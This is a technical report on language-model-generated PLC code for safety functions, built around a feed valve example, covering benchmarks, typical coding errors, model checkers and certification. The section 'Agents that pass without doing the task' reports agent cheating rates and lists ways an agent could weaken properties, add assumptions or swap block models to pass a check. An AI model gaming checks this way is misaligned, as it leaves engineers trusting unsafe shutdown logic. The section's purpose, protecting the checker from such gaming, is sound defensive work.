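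The largest recent test of Structured Text is CycleBench, the benchmark in *Compilation Is Not Correctness*. It has 301 tasks, mostly from public code collections. The researchers ran each generated program beside a reference program with the same inputs and compared every output after every scan. Eight models each wrote one program per task without any feedback. On average, 84.9% of the programs compiled and 74.6% behaved correctly. GPT-5.5 did best, with 96.7% and 84.4%. Longer programs were wrong much more often:

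| Lines in the reference program | Compiled | Correct on every scan |
|---|---|---|
| 1–20 | 90.8% | 87.2% |
| 21–40 | 88.6% | 80.4% |
| 41–80 | 72.9% | 54.6% |
| More than 80 | 72.7% | 48.6% |

The feed valve's draft has about ten lines, which puts it in the first row, where about one program in eight was wrong. Passing is not strong evidence that a program is correct, because the typical task had only 15 scans. Some of the models may also have seen the public programs in training.

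CycleBench feeds each program a fixed series of inputs, but in a plant, sensor readings depend on what the program has just done. To capture this, *PLCWorld* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) connected generated Structured Text to simulated machines, such as grippers, hoists and conveyors. Six models wrote three programs for each of 100 tasks, and each program ran under several conditions, for example with a faster or slower gripper. Easy tasks involve one basic function, medium ones several functions within one job, and hard ones separate jobs that share equipment. The table combines the results for the two kinds of task, moving devices and handling material.

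| Model | Success, easy | Success, medium | Success, hard | Runs that broke a safety rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 84% | 84% | 25% | 17% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 97% | 83% | 14% | 15% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80% | 69% | 19% | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 81% | 72% | 3% | 26% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 75% | 51% | 1% | 27% |
| GPT-4o | 9% | under 1% | 0% | 26% |

The last column leaves out programs that failed an initial format check and never ran. GPT-4o's success rates are low mainly because only 15% of its cases passed that check.

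Programs can complete a task and still be unsafe. Gemini 3.1 Pro's programs broke a safety rule in about one in eleven successful runs, for example by moving a device when an interlock should have prevented it. GPT-5.5's programs broke a safety rule in about 1% of runs on easy tasks, compared with 32% on hard material-handling tasks and 65% on hard motion-control tasks. The hard tasks required coordinating separate jobs, but they also had many more inputs and outputs, so the results don't show how much of the difference came from coordination. A single shutdown function like the feed valve's is closer to the easy tasks.

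As of early December 2026, no published PLC benchmark seems to cover the newest models, such as Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. They probably make fewer mistakes in PLC code than GPT-5.5, just as GPT-5.5 makes far fewer than GPT-4o.

### Mistakes that a compiler reports

A compiler finds most errors in a program's form. In a closer analysis of five of the CycleBench models, 146 of 1,505 programs failed to compile. *Compilation Is Not Correctness* reports that just over half of these had malformed statements or declarations, another 21 mixed incompatible data types, and 21 referred to invalid variables.

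Models also invent function blocks or use ones from the wrong manufacturer. The compiler rejects any block that isn't in the controller's library. Giving the model the right library helps. *AutoPLC* (2024) describes a system that gives the model a particular platform's functions and worked examples. On a set of 914 tasks for Siemens and Codesys, more than 90% of the system's programs compiled.

The danger is a block that exists on both platforms but behaves differently. Suppose a model stores the feed valve's trip in a latch called SR:

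```
TripLatch(S1 := TwoHigh, R := Press);
```

In IEC 61131-3, the SR block has inputs S1 and R, and S1 has priority, so high pressure overrides the reset button. The Siemens ladder block of the same name has inputs S and R1, and the reset has priority. A compiler would reject the wrong input names. But if the model renamed the inputs until the error disappeared, the program would compile, and holding the reset button would open the valve at 18 bar.

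### Mistakes that compile but fail a suitable test

Another 157 of the 1,505 programs compiled and ran but gave wrong outputs. A reviewer assigned each to one main category. A second person labelled a sample of 40 and agreed with the reviewer on 33. The right-hand column shows how each kind of mistake could appear at the feed valve.

| Mistake | Programs | Example at the feed valve |
|---|---|---|
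| Output not updated correctly | 43 | `ValveOpen` keeps its old value in one branch |
| Arithmetic or boundary | 35 | The program converts the reading to bar wrongly |
| Timing or order of calls | 25 | A delay uses the previous scan's reading |
| Reset or priority | 15 | The reset button overrides high pressure |
| Stored value lost or overwritten | 14 | A later line clears the trip |
| Edge detection | 13 | A held button counts as a new press |
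| Initial values | 9 | The valve opens briefly at power-up |
| Rounding | 3 | A reading just above the limit counts as below it |

**Order of statements.** GPT-4o wrote a shift register, which should move each stored bit one place along when a new bit arrives:

```
Q0 := D0;
Q1 := Q0;   (* Q0 already holds the new bit *)
Q2 := Q1;
Q3 := Q2;
```

The new bit spreads through the whole register in one scan. If all four bits are 1 and a 0 arrives, the result is 0000 instead of 0111. Assigning the bits in the opposite order fixes the error. A reset two scans later made the outputs correct again, so a test of only the final outputs would have passed.

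**Timers and edges.** A timer block keeps its own inputs and outputs between scans. One program in CycleBench called an off-delay timer before giving it the current sensor value, in roughly this way:

```
Delay(PT := T#5S);    (* IN still has its value from the last scan *)
Delay.IN := Motion;
Light := Delay.Q;
```

The light came on one scan late, which hardly matters for a light. But in a program that detects the moment a button is pressed, a one-scan error can make the program miss the press or count it twice.

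Testers can easily overlook these brief errors. Checking the outputs only at the end of each test would have missed 98 of the 157 faulty programs, and checking them every fifth scan would have missed 34.

**Types and scaling.** The compiler reports a type error only when it doesn't allow the combination. The following lines use whole numbers throughout, so they compile:

```
Bar1  := P1 / 10000 * 25;
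High1 := Bar1 > 16;
```

At 18 bar the reading is 7,200. Dividing it by 10,000 in whole-number arithmetic gives 0, so the program calculates a pressure of 0 bar and leaves the valve open. It would react only at 25 bar, the top of the scale. Multiplying by 25 first avoids this, but the result, 180,000, doesn't fit in a 16-bit integer. One test at 18 bar would reveal either mistake.

**Unsafe restart.** A model could also reduce the feed valve's logic to a single line:

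```
ValveOpen := NOT TwoHigh;
```

In one error, the valve closes at the right pressure but reopens by itself when the pressure falls. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) cites two machinery standards, EN ISO 13850 and EN 60204-1, for the principle of "no automatic restart". In that paper's design, the robot stays stopped after any safety stop until someone clears the cause and acknowledges it. A test that ends when the valve closes cannot detect this error, so the tester has to let the pressure fall and watch the valve for a while without pressing reset.

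### Mistakes that can pass the tests as well

Tests find only what their author thought to test. A missing fault signal is a typical example:

```
High1 := P1 > 6400;   (* should also be true if Fault1 is true *)
```

This works as long as the transmitter works. If the tester also forgot the sentence about faulty transmitters, or tested only normal readings, the program passes.

Models also assume that equipment does what the program has just commanded. Kim and colleagues describe a program that closes a gripper, waits a fixed time and then raises the lift:

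```
IF GripTimer.Q THEN LiftUp := TRUE; END_IF;
```

The program should have waited for the sensor that confirms the grip, instead of raising the lift when a timer runs out. If the gripper takes longer than the timer allows, the lift rises without the workpiece. The program would pass a test with a fast gripper, but the task description gave a range of response times that included slower ones.

Tu and colleagues compared programs in complete plant projects with reference outputs, both in normal operation and with readings beyond their limits. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash and all of SemaPLC's own checks switched on, the results were:

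| Outcome | Share of output checks |
|---|---|
| Correct | 54.1% |
| Output missing | 18.2% |
| Wrong value with a reading beyond its limit | 17.3% |
| Wrong value in normal operation | 7.1% |
| Program did not build or run | 3.3% |

Most of the wrong values appeared when a reading was beyond its limit, perhaps partly because more of the checks covered such cases. A safety function has to work in these cases, but engineers who tested only normal operation would have missed about seven in ten of the wrong values.

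The missing outputs are a form of missing requirement, since the program never delivers something the project needs. Zhang and de Sousa's model similarly left out one of several branches that should run in parallel. A compiler cannot detect this kind of omission. A tester will usually notice it when working from the written requirement, but not when writing a test for each branch in the generated program.

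A misread requirement is harder still to catch. In one of Kim and colleagues' tasks, a gripper has to hand a workpiece to a receiver, and a sensor confirms that the receiver has it. The model took the signal to mean that the receiver was ready:

```
IF Received THEN OpenGripper := TRUE; END_IF;
```

In one generated program, the gripper waits for confirmation of a handover that cannot happen until the gripper opens. The program came from an adapted version of Agents4PLC, whose formal properties contained the same misreading, so the program passed every property check. The error appeared in simulation, where the workpiece never moved. The wrong transmitter span at the feed valve is the same kind of mistake.

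Other checks can therefore remove many, but not all, faulty programs. CycleBench rebuilt SemaPLC with GPT-4o as the model, and only 46% of all its programs were correct. SemaPLC's own checks accepted 75 programs, of which 69 were correct and six were faulty. The faulty share fell from 54% of all programs to 8% of accepted ones, but the checks also failed to accept half of the correct programs.

### What the scores measure

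Some studies score generated code by how closely its text resembles a reference program. *Benchmarking and validation of prompting techniques for AI-assisted industrial PLC programming* compares 21 ways of writing prompts on 25 use cases for Siemens and Beckhoff systems. DeepSeek and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote programs in Structured Text and Instruction List, and two other models checked the syntax. The researchers combined BLEU, which compares the program's text with a reference; a language model's judgement of correctness, readability, modularity and safety; and human expert review. They report near-perfect scores for Structured Text, and more than twice the safety compliance of programs from unstructured prompts.

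BLEU counts how many runs of one to four consecutive words or symbols two texts share. In the feed valve example, the faulty draft and the repaired one contain the same 83 words and symbols, apart from a comment, and differ only in the order of two lines. Every run of up to three symbols matches, as do 78 of the 80 runs of four. The score is therefore

(1 × 1 × 1 × 78/80)^(1/4) ≈ 0.994.

A program that reopens the valve at 18 bar would score 99.4%. A correct program that used a certified voting block and a latch would score much lower because it would share far less text with the reference.

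Published results show the same problem. Tran and colleagues found that, with the improved prompts, GPT-4 wrote the most correct programs (36 of 63) but came fourth of six models on a more sophisticated measure of similarity. Code Llama scored slightly higher than GPT-4 on that measure with only 3 correct programs. Tu and colleagues checked whether programs contained expected text, such as the right constants and calls. Among the three older pipelines they tested, LLM4PLC had the best text score but the worst score when the programs ran.

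Having another model judge the code is better in principle, because a model can follow the logic. But it has to know what the program should do, and models often get that wrong. In CycleBench, eight models wrote tests for 24 tasks, including the output they expected after each scan. Of the 138 test sets that ran reliably on the reference program, only 75 accepted it. The other 63 each contained at least one wrong expectation, even though 84% of the expected scans were right overall. Wrong expectations could also lead a model to accept faulty programs, so the prompting benchmark's expert review deserves more weight than its other two measures. The benchmark also limits its safety claims to logic and meaning, and leaves real-time behaviour and physical faults to later hardware tests.

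Compilation rates are even less informative about safety. Kim and colleagues' adapted version of AutoPLC produced programs that compiled for 94 of 100 tasks, but 179 of the 452 runs of those programs failed the task or broke a safety rule. Compilers can also reject good programs. One rejected 31 of the 100 reference programs in PLCWorld because of how they converted or mixed number types, although all 100 completed their tasks safely after the conversions in some of them were rewritten.

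Even good tests of a program's behaviour usually count every mistake equally. A program that keeps the feed valve closed for no reason and one that never closes it each count as one failure, but only the second can burst the vessel. Of these benchmarks, PLCWorld comes closest to what an assessor needs, because it reports broken safety rules separately from failed tasks.

### Comparison with human PLC programmers

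Neither CycleBench nor PLCWorld had engineers write programs for the same tasks, and there seems to be no published figure for how often PLC programmers make mistakes in comparable work. So nobody can say whether a model that gets one short program in eight wrong is better or worse than a human programmer.

People also appear to make mistakes in such tasks. Four practitioners reviewed PLCWorld's 100 specifications, and the researchers revised 18 as a result. But the problems were unclear or incomplete task descriptions, not faults in control programs, and they don't provide an error rate. Comparing a model's first draft with an engineer's finished program would also be unfair, because the engineer has usually compiled and tried it several times. Even simple versions of these steps helped the models in CycleBench. The share of correct programs rose from 74.6% to 83.3% when each model wrote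 five drafts, repaired those that didn't compile and used its own tests to choose one.

To settle the matter, a study would need to give engineers and current models the same real, unpublished requirements for safety functions and have both write ladder or function block diagrams for a safety PLC. Zhang and de Sousa list ten datasets from earlier work and criticise six as too small and three for containing material that is publicly available online, which models may have seen in training. Both groups should have the same compiler, simulator and time limit. A separate team, without knowing who wrote each program, would compare outputs after every scan, simulate the plant's response, and check properties that neither group had seen. The team would also record whether each fault could leave the plant in a dangerous state.

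The number of programs depends on the difference the study has to detect. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference *d* between two error rates with average *p*, at the usual 5% significance level, each group has to write about

16*p*(1 − *p*) / *d*²

programs. To tell an error rate of 10% from one of 5%, that comes to about 440 programs per group. At half a day each, the engineers' share would take 220 working days, which is expensive but possible for a group of companies.

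An assessor cares more about the faults that remain after review and testing. If the remaining rates were 1% and 0.5%, each group would have to write about 4,800 programs to detect the difference. Measuring separately how often the checks miss a faulty draft would take less work. If the checks caught about 300 faulty drafts without a miss, the same arithmetic as for failure-free tests would put the miss rate below 1 in 100 for drafts of that kind, with 95% confidence. A model can supply 300 faulty drafts in an afternoon. Collecting as many from engineers would take much longer, unless companies were willing to share the faulty versions their reviews have already caught.

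## What verification of controller programs leaves unchecked

In theory, a sound model checker misses no program that breaks the stated property. This helps with the feed valve only if the checker's model behaves like the real controller, the property matches what the plant needs, and the checker has no bugs that produce false proofs. Published work on the main tools for PLC programs includes examples of each condition failing.

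### PLCverif and the ESBMC tools

CERN built PLCverif for its own controllers and made it open source in September 2020. It translates a program into a mathematical model and passes the model to one of four existing model checkers (Lopez-Miguel, Tournier and Fernandez, *PLCverif*, 2022). It reads Siemens' version of Structured Text, called SCL, and the low-level Statement List. Engineers can also import Siemens safety programs drawn as function block diagrams. In 2022 PLCverif covered 55% of Statement List instructions and 25% of SCL instructions for S7-1200 and S7-1500 controllers. The SCL figure looks low mainly because the count excludes basic arithmetic and logic.

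Engineers have used PLCverif on real safety systems. *Applying Model Checking to Highly-Configurable Safety Critical Software* (Fernández, Lopez-Miguel and colleagues) describes model checking of the personnel protection program for CERN's SPS accelerator. This large function block program runs on a Siemens safety PLC and has a different configuration for each access zone. *Formal Verification of PLCs as a Service* (Lopez-Miguel, Fernández Adiego and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar project at GSI, a German accelerator centre. That program keeps people out of areas exposed to particle beams, and it has too many configurations to test them all. The teams corrected the discrepancies they found until the program matched its formal requirements.

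Researchers in Manchester and Manaus built the newer tools on the general model checker ESBMC. They published a version called ESBMC-PLC+ in June 2026 and a much revised account of ESBMC-PLC with results from October.

| | PLCverif | ESBMC-PLC+, June 2026 | ESBMC-PLC, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Languages | SCL, Statement List, imported safety function block diagrams | Ladder diagram, Structured Text | Ladder diagram |
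| Blocks | Timers, an up-down counter, several Siemens safety blocks | Timers, counters, edge triggers | Timers, counters, basic arithmetic |
| Evidence | Real installations | 18 small programs | 241 benchmark programs, 217 of them by the tool's authors |
| Used on a real safety system | Yes | No, a research prototype | None reported |

The October version does not cover comparison blocks, so it would reject a ladder diagram that compares a pressure reading with 6,400. The feed valve's engineers could therefore use it only for the voting and reset logic.

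### How the tools performed

The October paper, *ESBMC-PLC*, reports that the tool correctly proved 127 of the 241 benchmark programs safe and found violations in 90. It rejected 17 as outside its scope. Seven more proofs did not count because they depended on an arithmetic overflow. PLCverif, run with the model checker NuSMV on 207 of the programs, gave the same result as ESBMC-PLC on each one and took at most two seconds per run.

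That agreement is more useful than the speed comparison in the June paper, *ESBMC-PLC+*. On programs with two integer timers, ESBMC-PLC+ was 400 to 2,000 times faster than nuXmv, one of PLCverif's model checkers. With eight timers, nuXmv had not finished after two minutes. But the comparison used only four programs, each in a safe and a faulty version, and the researchers converted them for nuXmv with their own translator. PLCverif simplifies a program before checking it, and in October it handled ten programs with timers without difficulty.

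The October results also weaken the case for the Structured Text route, which compiles the program to C and checks the C. When the researchers sent ladder programs through the same compiler, ESBMC proved only 2 of the 128 that it could prove directly. After they added facts about the compiler's internal variables by hand, it proved another 117.

PLCverif did better on properties that depend on a longer history, such as two redundant counters always agreeing. ESBMC-PLC found the planted faults in such programs but could not prove any of the correct ones, while PLCverif proved them all. ESBMC-PLC reports "unknown" in these cases, so engineers lose time but don't gain false confidence.

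None of this shows that the ESBMC tools can handle a plant-wide shutdown system. The researchers also collected 413 ladder programs from public GitHub projects, of which the tool accepted 115. The 104 they could compare with another compiler's output had a median of six elements (contacts, coils and blocks), and the largest had 77. None of the test programs came from a commercial programming environment. PLCverif has a better record on large programs, but in 2022 some CERN projects were still too big to check as a whole. Engineers could check the parts separately, but they had no general method for combining the results.

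### When the model differs from the controller

Suppose the feed valve's input card represents 25 bar as 27,648 instead of 10,000. A language model writes these lines to convert the reading to tenths of a bar:

```
Tenths1 := Raw1 * 10 / 1106;
High1   := (Tenths1 >= 160) OR Fault1;
```

At 25 bar, the multiplication gives 276,480. A checker that models the variables as 32-bit integers has room for this number. It calculates 249 tenths, or 24.9 bar, and the valve closes. A controller that calculates in 16 bits can hold nothing above 32,767, so the number wraps round:

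276,480 − 4 × 65,536 = 14,336.

Dividing by 1,106 gives 12, so the program calculates a pressure of 1.2 bar and leaves the valve open. No reading can make the program close the valve, because even the maximum of 32,767 gives only 29, or 2.9 bar. The proof, though valid for the model, would be wrong about the plant. An earlier version of ESBMC-PLC made this mistake by modelling 16-bit integers as 32-bit ones, and the researchers have since corrected it.

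*ESBMC-Arduino* (Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior, 2026) examines how the same program can behave differently on different small Arduino-based controllers. In its example, a tank alarm should sound at 80% of full scale. The program multiplies a sensor reading of 898, about 88%, by 100 to get 89,800. That number is too large for a 16-bit board's integers, so it wraps around to a smaller one. The program then calculates 23%, and the alarm stays silent. The same program is correct on a 32-bit board.

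To avoid false alarms, the checker needs the range of readings the hardware can produce as well as the 16-bit setting. When Dantas and colleagues checked 123 public programs at 16 bits without that range, the checker reported overflows in 54, all of them false alarms. The checker had included readings such as −32,764, which the boards' input circuits cannot produce. Limiting the readings to between 0 and 1,023 removed every false alarm, but the 54 programs were then classed as "unknown" rather than "safe", so the number of proved programs stayed at 32.

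The study found no genuine overflow in the public programs, so the problem may be rare in simple logic. However, the sample included few programs with a lot of analogue scaling, and nothing was run on physical boards. Any limit on the readings is also an assumption that someone has to check. If the feed valve's card can report values above 27,648 when a pressure goes off the scale, a model that stops at 27,648 leaves out those readings, which matter most.

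Scan times can also differ from those the proof assumes. In one test in the October paper, the tool proved that a timer would respond within 50 milliseconds if every scan took 10 milliseconds. When a single scan took 40 milliseconds, the response took 80. The proof remains useful if engineers account for the slowest scan the controller allows. The tool also checks properties only at the end of a scan, so it would miss an output that is briefly on at power-up, before the first scan finishes.

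Safety PLC programs are harder to verify because manufacturers hide the code of many library blocks. The GSI program used a Siemens block called FDBACK, which raises an error when a feedback signal stays wrong for too long. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues had to reconstruct it from the manual and a simulator. They recorded six sequences of 25 scans, wrote about 100 lines of code to imitate the block, and used PLCverif to confirm that the imitation reproduced every recorded result. This doesn't show that the imitation matches the block on other sequences. The manufacturer could remove most of the doubt by supplying its own model of the block.

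### Wrong, empty and missing properties

In the feed valve's requirement, a faulty transmitter counts as high. Suppose the language model forgets this and writes `High1 := P1 > 6400;` for the first transmitter and similar lines for the others. The rest of the repaired program stays the same. The person who writes the property forgets it too:

> At the end of every scan, if at least two transmitters read above 6,400, `ValveOpen` is false.

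The checker proves this property. Suppose transmitter 1 fails and reads 0, while transmitter 2 reads 7,200 and transmitter 3 reads 5,000. Under the requirement, two transmitters count as high and the valve must close, but the program counts only one and leaves the valve open.

Even the full program, verified against the full property, can fail to respond to a faulty transmitter. The checker treats `Fault1` as an input that may be true or false, and proves that the program responds correctly to both. If nobody has connected `Fault1` to the input card's diagnostic signal, it stays false when the transmitter fails, so the program never receives the fault even though the proof is correct. A technician would find the missing connection by setting one transmitter high, disconnecting another and watching the valve.

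A property can also be empty, meaning it holds whatever the program does. If someone types a limit of 64,000 instead of 6,400, no reading can exceed it, and a program that never closes the valve passes. The October version of ESBMC-PLC checks whether the condition in a property can ever occur. It found 2 empty properties among 207, while another 144 had forms the check doesn't cover. An incomplete model can have the same effect. An earlier tool from the same group left timers out of a traffic-light program, so the orange light never came on in the model and every property about it held.

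A wrong property can look reasonable. In an example from the June paper, a program runs motor A, waits for a timer, then stops A and starts motor B. The paper requires that the motors never run together and that B never runs while A is off. Together, these properties forbid B from ever running. The checker found a violation of the second property at the handover, and the paper calls this a real safety defect, although the program is meant to make that handover. In a pipeline that returns counterexamples to a language model, the second property would push the model towards a program that never starts motor B.

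According to Lopez-Miguel and colleagues, incomplete requirements were the most common discrepancy CERN found when checking PLC programs, ahead of bugs in the code. Typically, the requirements give one condition for switching an output on and another for switching it off, but don't specify which has priority when both hold. An example is whether high pressure overrides the feed valve's reset button. Formal verification helps because people have to decide the priority before they can write the property.

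Engineers can test a set of properties by breaking a correct program on purpose and seeing whether the checker notices. For the repaired feed valve program, the results would be:

| Deliberate mistake | "Closed whenever two transmitters are high or faulty" | "Reopens only on a reset with fewer than two high or faulty" |
|---|---|---|
| Swap the reset and trip lines | Fails | Fails |
| Raise the limit to 8,000 | Fails | Fails |
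| Leave out `Fault1` | Fails | Fails |
| Reopen the valve when the pressure falls | Passes | Fails |
| Never open the valve | Passes | Passes |

The last row shows that the set needs a third property, that the valve can open at all. This method takes little effort, and a language model could supply hundreds of deliberate mistakes. It won't reveal a requirement nobody thought of, or a transmitter span that is wrong in both the program and the properties.

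### The compiler and the firmware

A proof about a ladder diagram doesn't cover the compiler that turns it into machine code or the firmware that runs it. This gap is serious on an Arduino board but smaller on a safety PLC, because a certification body has assessed the PLC's firmware and programming software. Engineers still have to show that the checker and the controller received the same program. PLCverif, for example, works on an exported copy of a function block diagram, which it translates into Statement List before building its model.

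The ESBMC researchers tested their translation by comparing it with the output of MATIEC, an open-source PLC compiler. The two gave the same results after one scan, for all inputs, on each of the 104 GitHub programs the researchers could compare. The comparison would not reveal a mistake common to both, and the researchers name a comparison with a commercial controller as a next step.

Anthropic proved properties of compiled code for software libraries, but doing the same on a safety PLC would probably require the manufacturer's help. Without such a proof, engineers can run the compiled program on the controller and compare its outputs with the model's, scan by scan. When a check fails, PLCverif can write the counterexample's inputs to a file for replay on a simulator or a real PLC. A passed check produces no counterexample, so testers need their own cases, such as the 108 combinations for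 the feed valve.

### Confidence in the checker

A checker is a T2 tool, and EL-Sayed points out that the 2010 edition of IEC 61508 doesn't scale its requirements for such tools to the SIL, but the draft scheme for the third edition does. Under that scheme, if nothing else would catch the mistakes of a tool that looks for errors, the tool needs confidence level 1 for a safety function with an impact of 2, and level 3 for one with an impact of 4. If the engineers also check the tool's direct output in a way that catches its errors, the tool needs no confidence level for an impact of 2, and level 1 for an impact of 4.

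Level 1 seems low for a checker whose proof replaces a review. The October paper lists 17 defects that its authors found while developing ESBMC-PLC, and 6 of them could have led the tool to "prove" a false property. In one case, an output was supposed to switch on if a signal was true or a number exceeded 3. The tool dropped the comparison without warning and proved that the output switched on only when the signal was true. A similar defect could drop the feed valve's comparison with 6,400.

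The researchers fixed each of the six defects or made the tool reject the programs that triggered it. Their publishing the list is a good reason to trust them more, and an assessor should ask any supplier for a similar list. Other checkers have similar problems. A C verifier called 2LS reported 11 of 83 programs with known violations as safe.

Using two independent checkers is a practical defence against bugs in either one. PLCverif with NuSMV uses neither ESBMC-PLC's translator nor its proof engine, so a bug in one tool is unlikely to affect the other. The 207 matching results are good evidence that both tools work correctly on small ladder programs, but if both are given the same wrong property, they will accept the same wrong program.

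The ESBMC researchers used Claude to write and review parts of the tool's code, then reviewed and tested that code themselves. Claude's involvement is no reason to reject the tool, but if Claude also wrote the feed valve's program, an assessor could reasonably question whether the tool is an independent check, since both might contain the same misunderstanding of, say, how a timer works.

### Who writes the properties

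At GSI, the facility's engineers wrote the requirements because they knew the installation best, one CERN team wrote the program, and a separate CERN team checked it. Few plants could easily copy this division of work. *Working Together for Safer Systems*, by Lopez-Miguel, Fernández Adiego and colleagues, reports that formal verification is not yet common in the process industry, mainly because it is complex and needs experts.

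A language model could reduce the need for experts by drafting the properties. The drafts are easier to review in PLCverif, which provides sentence patterns in plain English that users complete with conditions from the program. In one pattern, if a first condition is true at the end of a cycle, a second must be true at the end of the same cycle. The feed valve's main property fits this pattern well. An engineer who doesn't know temporal logic could read the completed sentence and compare it with the requirement.

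The evidence so far gives little reason to skip that comparison. Tests that models wrote for CycleBench often contained the wrong expected results, and Kim et al. and Tu et al. each found faulty formal properties in their research tasks. None of these findings measures how accurately models turn plant requirements into properties. To measure that, researchers would need requirements with reference properties from independent engineers. They would then count how often a generated set of properties accepts every correct program and rejects every program with a planted fault.

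I would let a model draft properties for the feed valve, preferably not the one that wrote the program. The engineer should still take each number from the transmitter's data sheet, and someone who hasn't seen the program should approve the final text.

### Agents that pass without doing the task

An agent that keeps working until a check passes can finish by correcting the program or by weakening the check. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (December 2026), from the security company Gray Swan, measured how often agents cheated across 25 scenarios. The rate was 0.8% of runs for GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2, 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The rates for PLC work may be quite different, but even at 0.8%, a company that ran 1,000 such tasks would expect about eight cases.

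At the feed valve, an agent would have several easy options:

- delete the property or change its limit to 8,000
- add an assumption that the reset button is never on while the pressure is high
- reduce the check to one scan, which the original faulty draft passes
- replace the model of a library block with one that behaves more conveniently

PLCverif lets users write properties as special comments inside the program, so an agent with permission to edit the program can also edit the properties.

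The agent must not be able to change the properties, the checker or its settings. It should submit the program to a separate computer, which reads the properties, the input ranges and the models of library blocks from files that the agent cannot write to, and returns only the result and any counterexample. If a property seems wrong, as with the two motors, the agent should be able to report it to an engineer, who decides whether to change it. The engineers would have to protect the check in the same way from a programmer in a hurry.

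### What would settle the matter

Much of the remaining disagreement is about whether the result of a passed check would also hold on a real safety PLC. A trial could test this using one named controller and one fixed version of a checker that supports the controller's safety language. The manufacturer would supply models of its library blocks and the rules for arithmetic and timing. The testers would run long input sequences through both the checker's model and the physical controller and compare every output after every scan. The tests would include readings at the ends of the scale and scans of the maximum length.

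Engineers who had not seen the programs would write and approve the properties for a set of real safety functions. A separate team would then plant faults in otherwise correct programs. If the checker rejected all of about 300 faulty programs, the testers could claim a miss rate below 1 in 100 for faults of that kind. They should also report how many correct programs the checker rejected or could not decide, because a checker that often returns "unknown" would leave much of the work to human reviewers.

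Some of the planted faults should be in the requirements. The trial could, for instance, remove the sentence about faulty transmitters before the engineers write the properties. The checker cannot detect that omission, so the result would measure how often the engineers notice it.

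## What assessors, regulators and equipment makers accept today

Nobody seems to have published a certificate or an assessment report for a safety PLC program written with a language model. A maker that had one would probably advertise it. Siemens' *Eigen Engineering Agent* and Schneider Electric's *Engineering at scale* (2025) both promote assistants that write PLC code, but neither mentions one.

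The lack of published approvals is weak evidence that assessors reject generated code. The program for one plant normally gets no certificate of its own, and the assessment report usually stays with the plant's owner. An engineer who thinks of the model as something like a textbook may not have told the assessor they used it. Refusals would also stay private, so other engineers can't learn which evidence fell short.

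### Certificates that cover something else

Certification bodies have approved several things that sound close to a generated safety program:

| Certificate | What the certification body judged | What it shows about a generated program for the feed valve |
|---|---|---|
| Safety PLC | The controller's hardware, firmware and programming software | The controller will run the program as written |
| Siemens' Safety Matrix | A conventional tool that configures safety controllers from a table | The tool will translate the table reliably, even if a model filled it in wrongly |
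| Dongfeng's ISO/PAS 8800 certificate | A carmaker's management processes for AI in vehicles | Nothing directly |

TÜV Rheinland (2026) announced in August that it had completed its first certification under ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for AI in safety-related vehicle systems. The certificate covers the management processes of the product development and research centre of Dongfeng, a Chinese state-owned carmaker. It doesn't approve a particular vehicle or neural network. The specification deals with AI that runs inside the car, where its data, training and behaviour on the road can all affect safety. A ladder diagram written by a language model is fixed code, with no training data or learned behaviour of its own.

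Even for AI in cars, people disagree about what the specification, ISO/PAS 8800, requires. Molly O'Brien, who assesses safety software at the certification company exida, describes it as open-ended in *AI & Safety in Automotive Applications* (2025). Developers can choose their own techniques, but the industry hasn't agreed how to show that they have reduced the risk from AI to an acceptable level.

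Another route would be to certify the language model itself, which Les Chambers expects people will have to do. TÜV Austria's *Trusted AI* slides (2023) listed code completion among the uses of generative models but left open how anyone could certify such models and who would be responsible for what. For machine learning in general, TÜV Austria wanted a precise definition of the application, minimum performance requirements based on risk, and statistical tests on independent samples. A company could perhaps meet those conditions for a model that only fills in cause-and-effect matrices of one format, but "writes PLC code" is too loose a description to draw a test sample from.

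### What an assessor looks for in software

O'Brien lists techniques that assessors expect for ordinary software and the purpose of each. The right-hand column adds an example from the feed valve.

| Technique | Purpose | Example at the feed valve |
|---|---|---|
| Tracing requirements to the code | Confirm that the software fulfils every requirement | Find the rung that treats a faulty transmitter as high |
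| Code coverage analysis | Confirm that the software contains only what the requirements ask for | Find a rung that no test of the requirements exercises |
| Static code analysis | Confirm that the code follows the coding standard | Find an output that two rungs both write |
| Statement and branch testing | Run every line at least once | Try the reset rung with the button on and off |
| Unit and module testing | Confirm that the parts behave as expected | Test the two-out-of-three vote alone |
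| Testing at internal interfaces | Confirm that information flows correctly between parts | Check that the vote's result reaches the stored trip |

None of these techniques applies directly to a typical neural network, because nobody can point to the part of the network that implements a given requirement. O'Brien is writing about AI that runs inside a product. Generated code is an easier case, because the rungs that implement a requirement can be identified in a ladder diagram written by a model. An assessor can ask for every item in the table, as with any other ladder diagram.

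Coverage analysis deserves more attention than it usually gets for a program this small, because a model may add something that nobody requested. Suppose it has seen many programs with a maintenance bypass and puts this line after the one that sets the trip:

```
IF Maintenance THEN Trip := FALSE; END_IF;
```

The tests for the three sentences of the feed valve's requirement would all pass, since none of them switches `Maintenance` on. But the assignment inside the `IF` would never run, and a coverage tool would report it. In a ladder diagram, the equivalent sign is a contact that stays off in every test. A coverage tool can't find a sentence missing from the requirement, because there is no code for it to report.

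### How safety programs get written in process plants

Many plants follow a less orderly process than the standards describe. Ed Marszal, who has worked on the American committee for process safety systems since 1994, discusses clause 12.3 of IEC 61511, on application program design, in an episode of the Kenexis podcast. The original American standard of 1996 had no software requirements. IEC 61511 introduced them in 2003, the 2016 edition simplified them, and the committee is now simplifying them again.

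Marszal complains that the early text imagined one engineer writing a specification, a dedicated programmer coding from it, and someone else verifying the result. At a firm that builds control systems, the person who writes the code very likely wrote the specification too, and may have wired the cabinet. Marszal thinks AI coding tools make the old division even less realistic, and expects engineers to need the whole range of skills from risk analysis to coding.

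This could make it easier to use a model, because an engineer who understands the whole function is the right person to judge its draft. But the same engineer might also write the requirement, prompt the model and check the result, which could remove a safeguard. Even a small integration firm can have a colleague write the expected test results, and this practice seems worth keeping whatever requirements the next edition drops.

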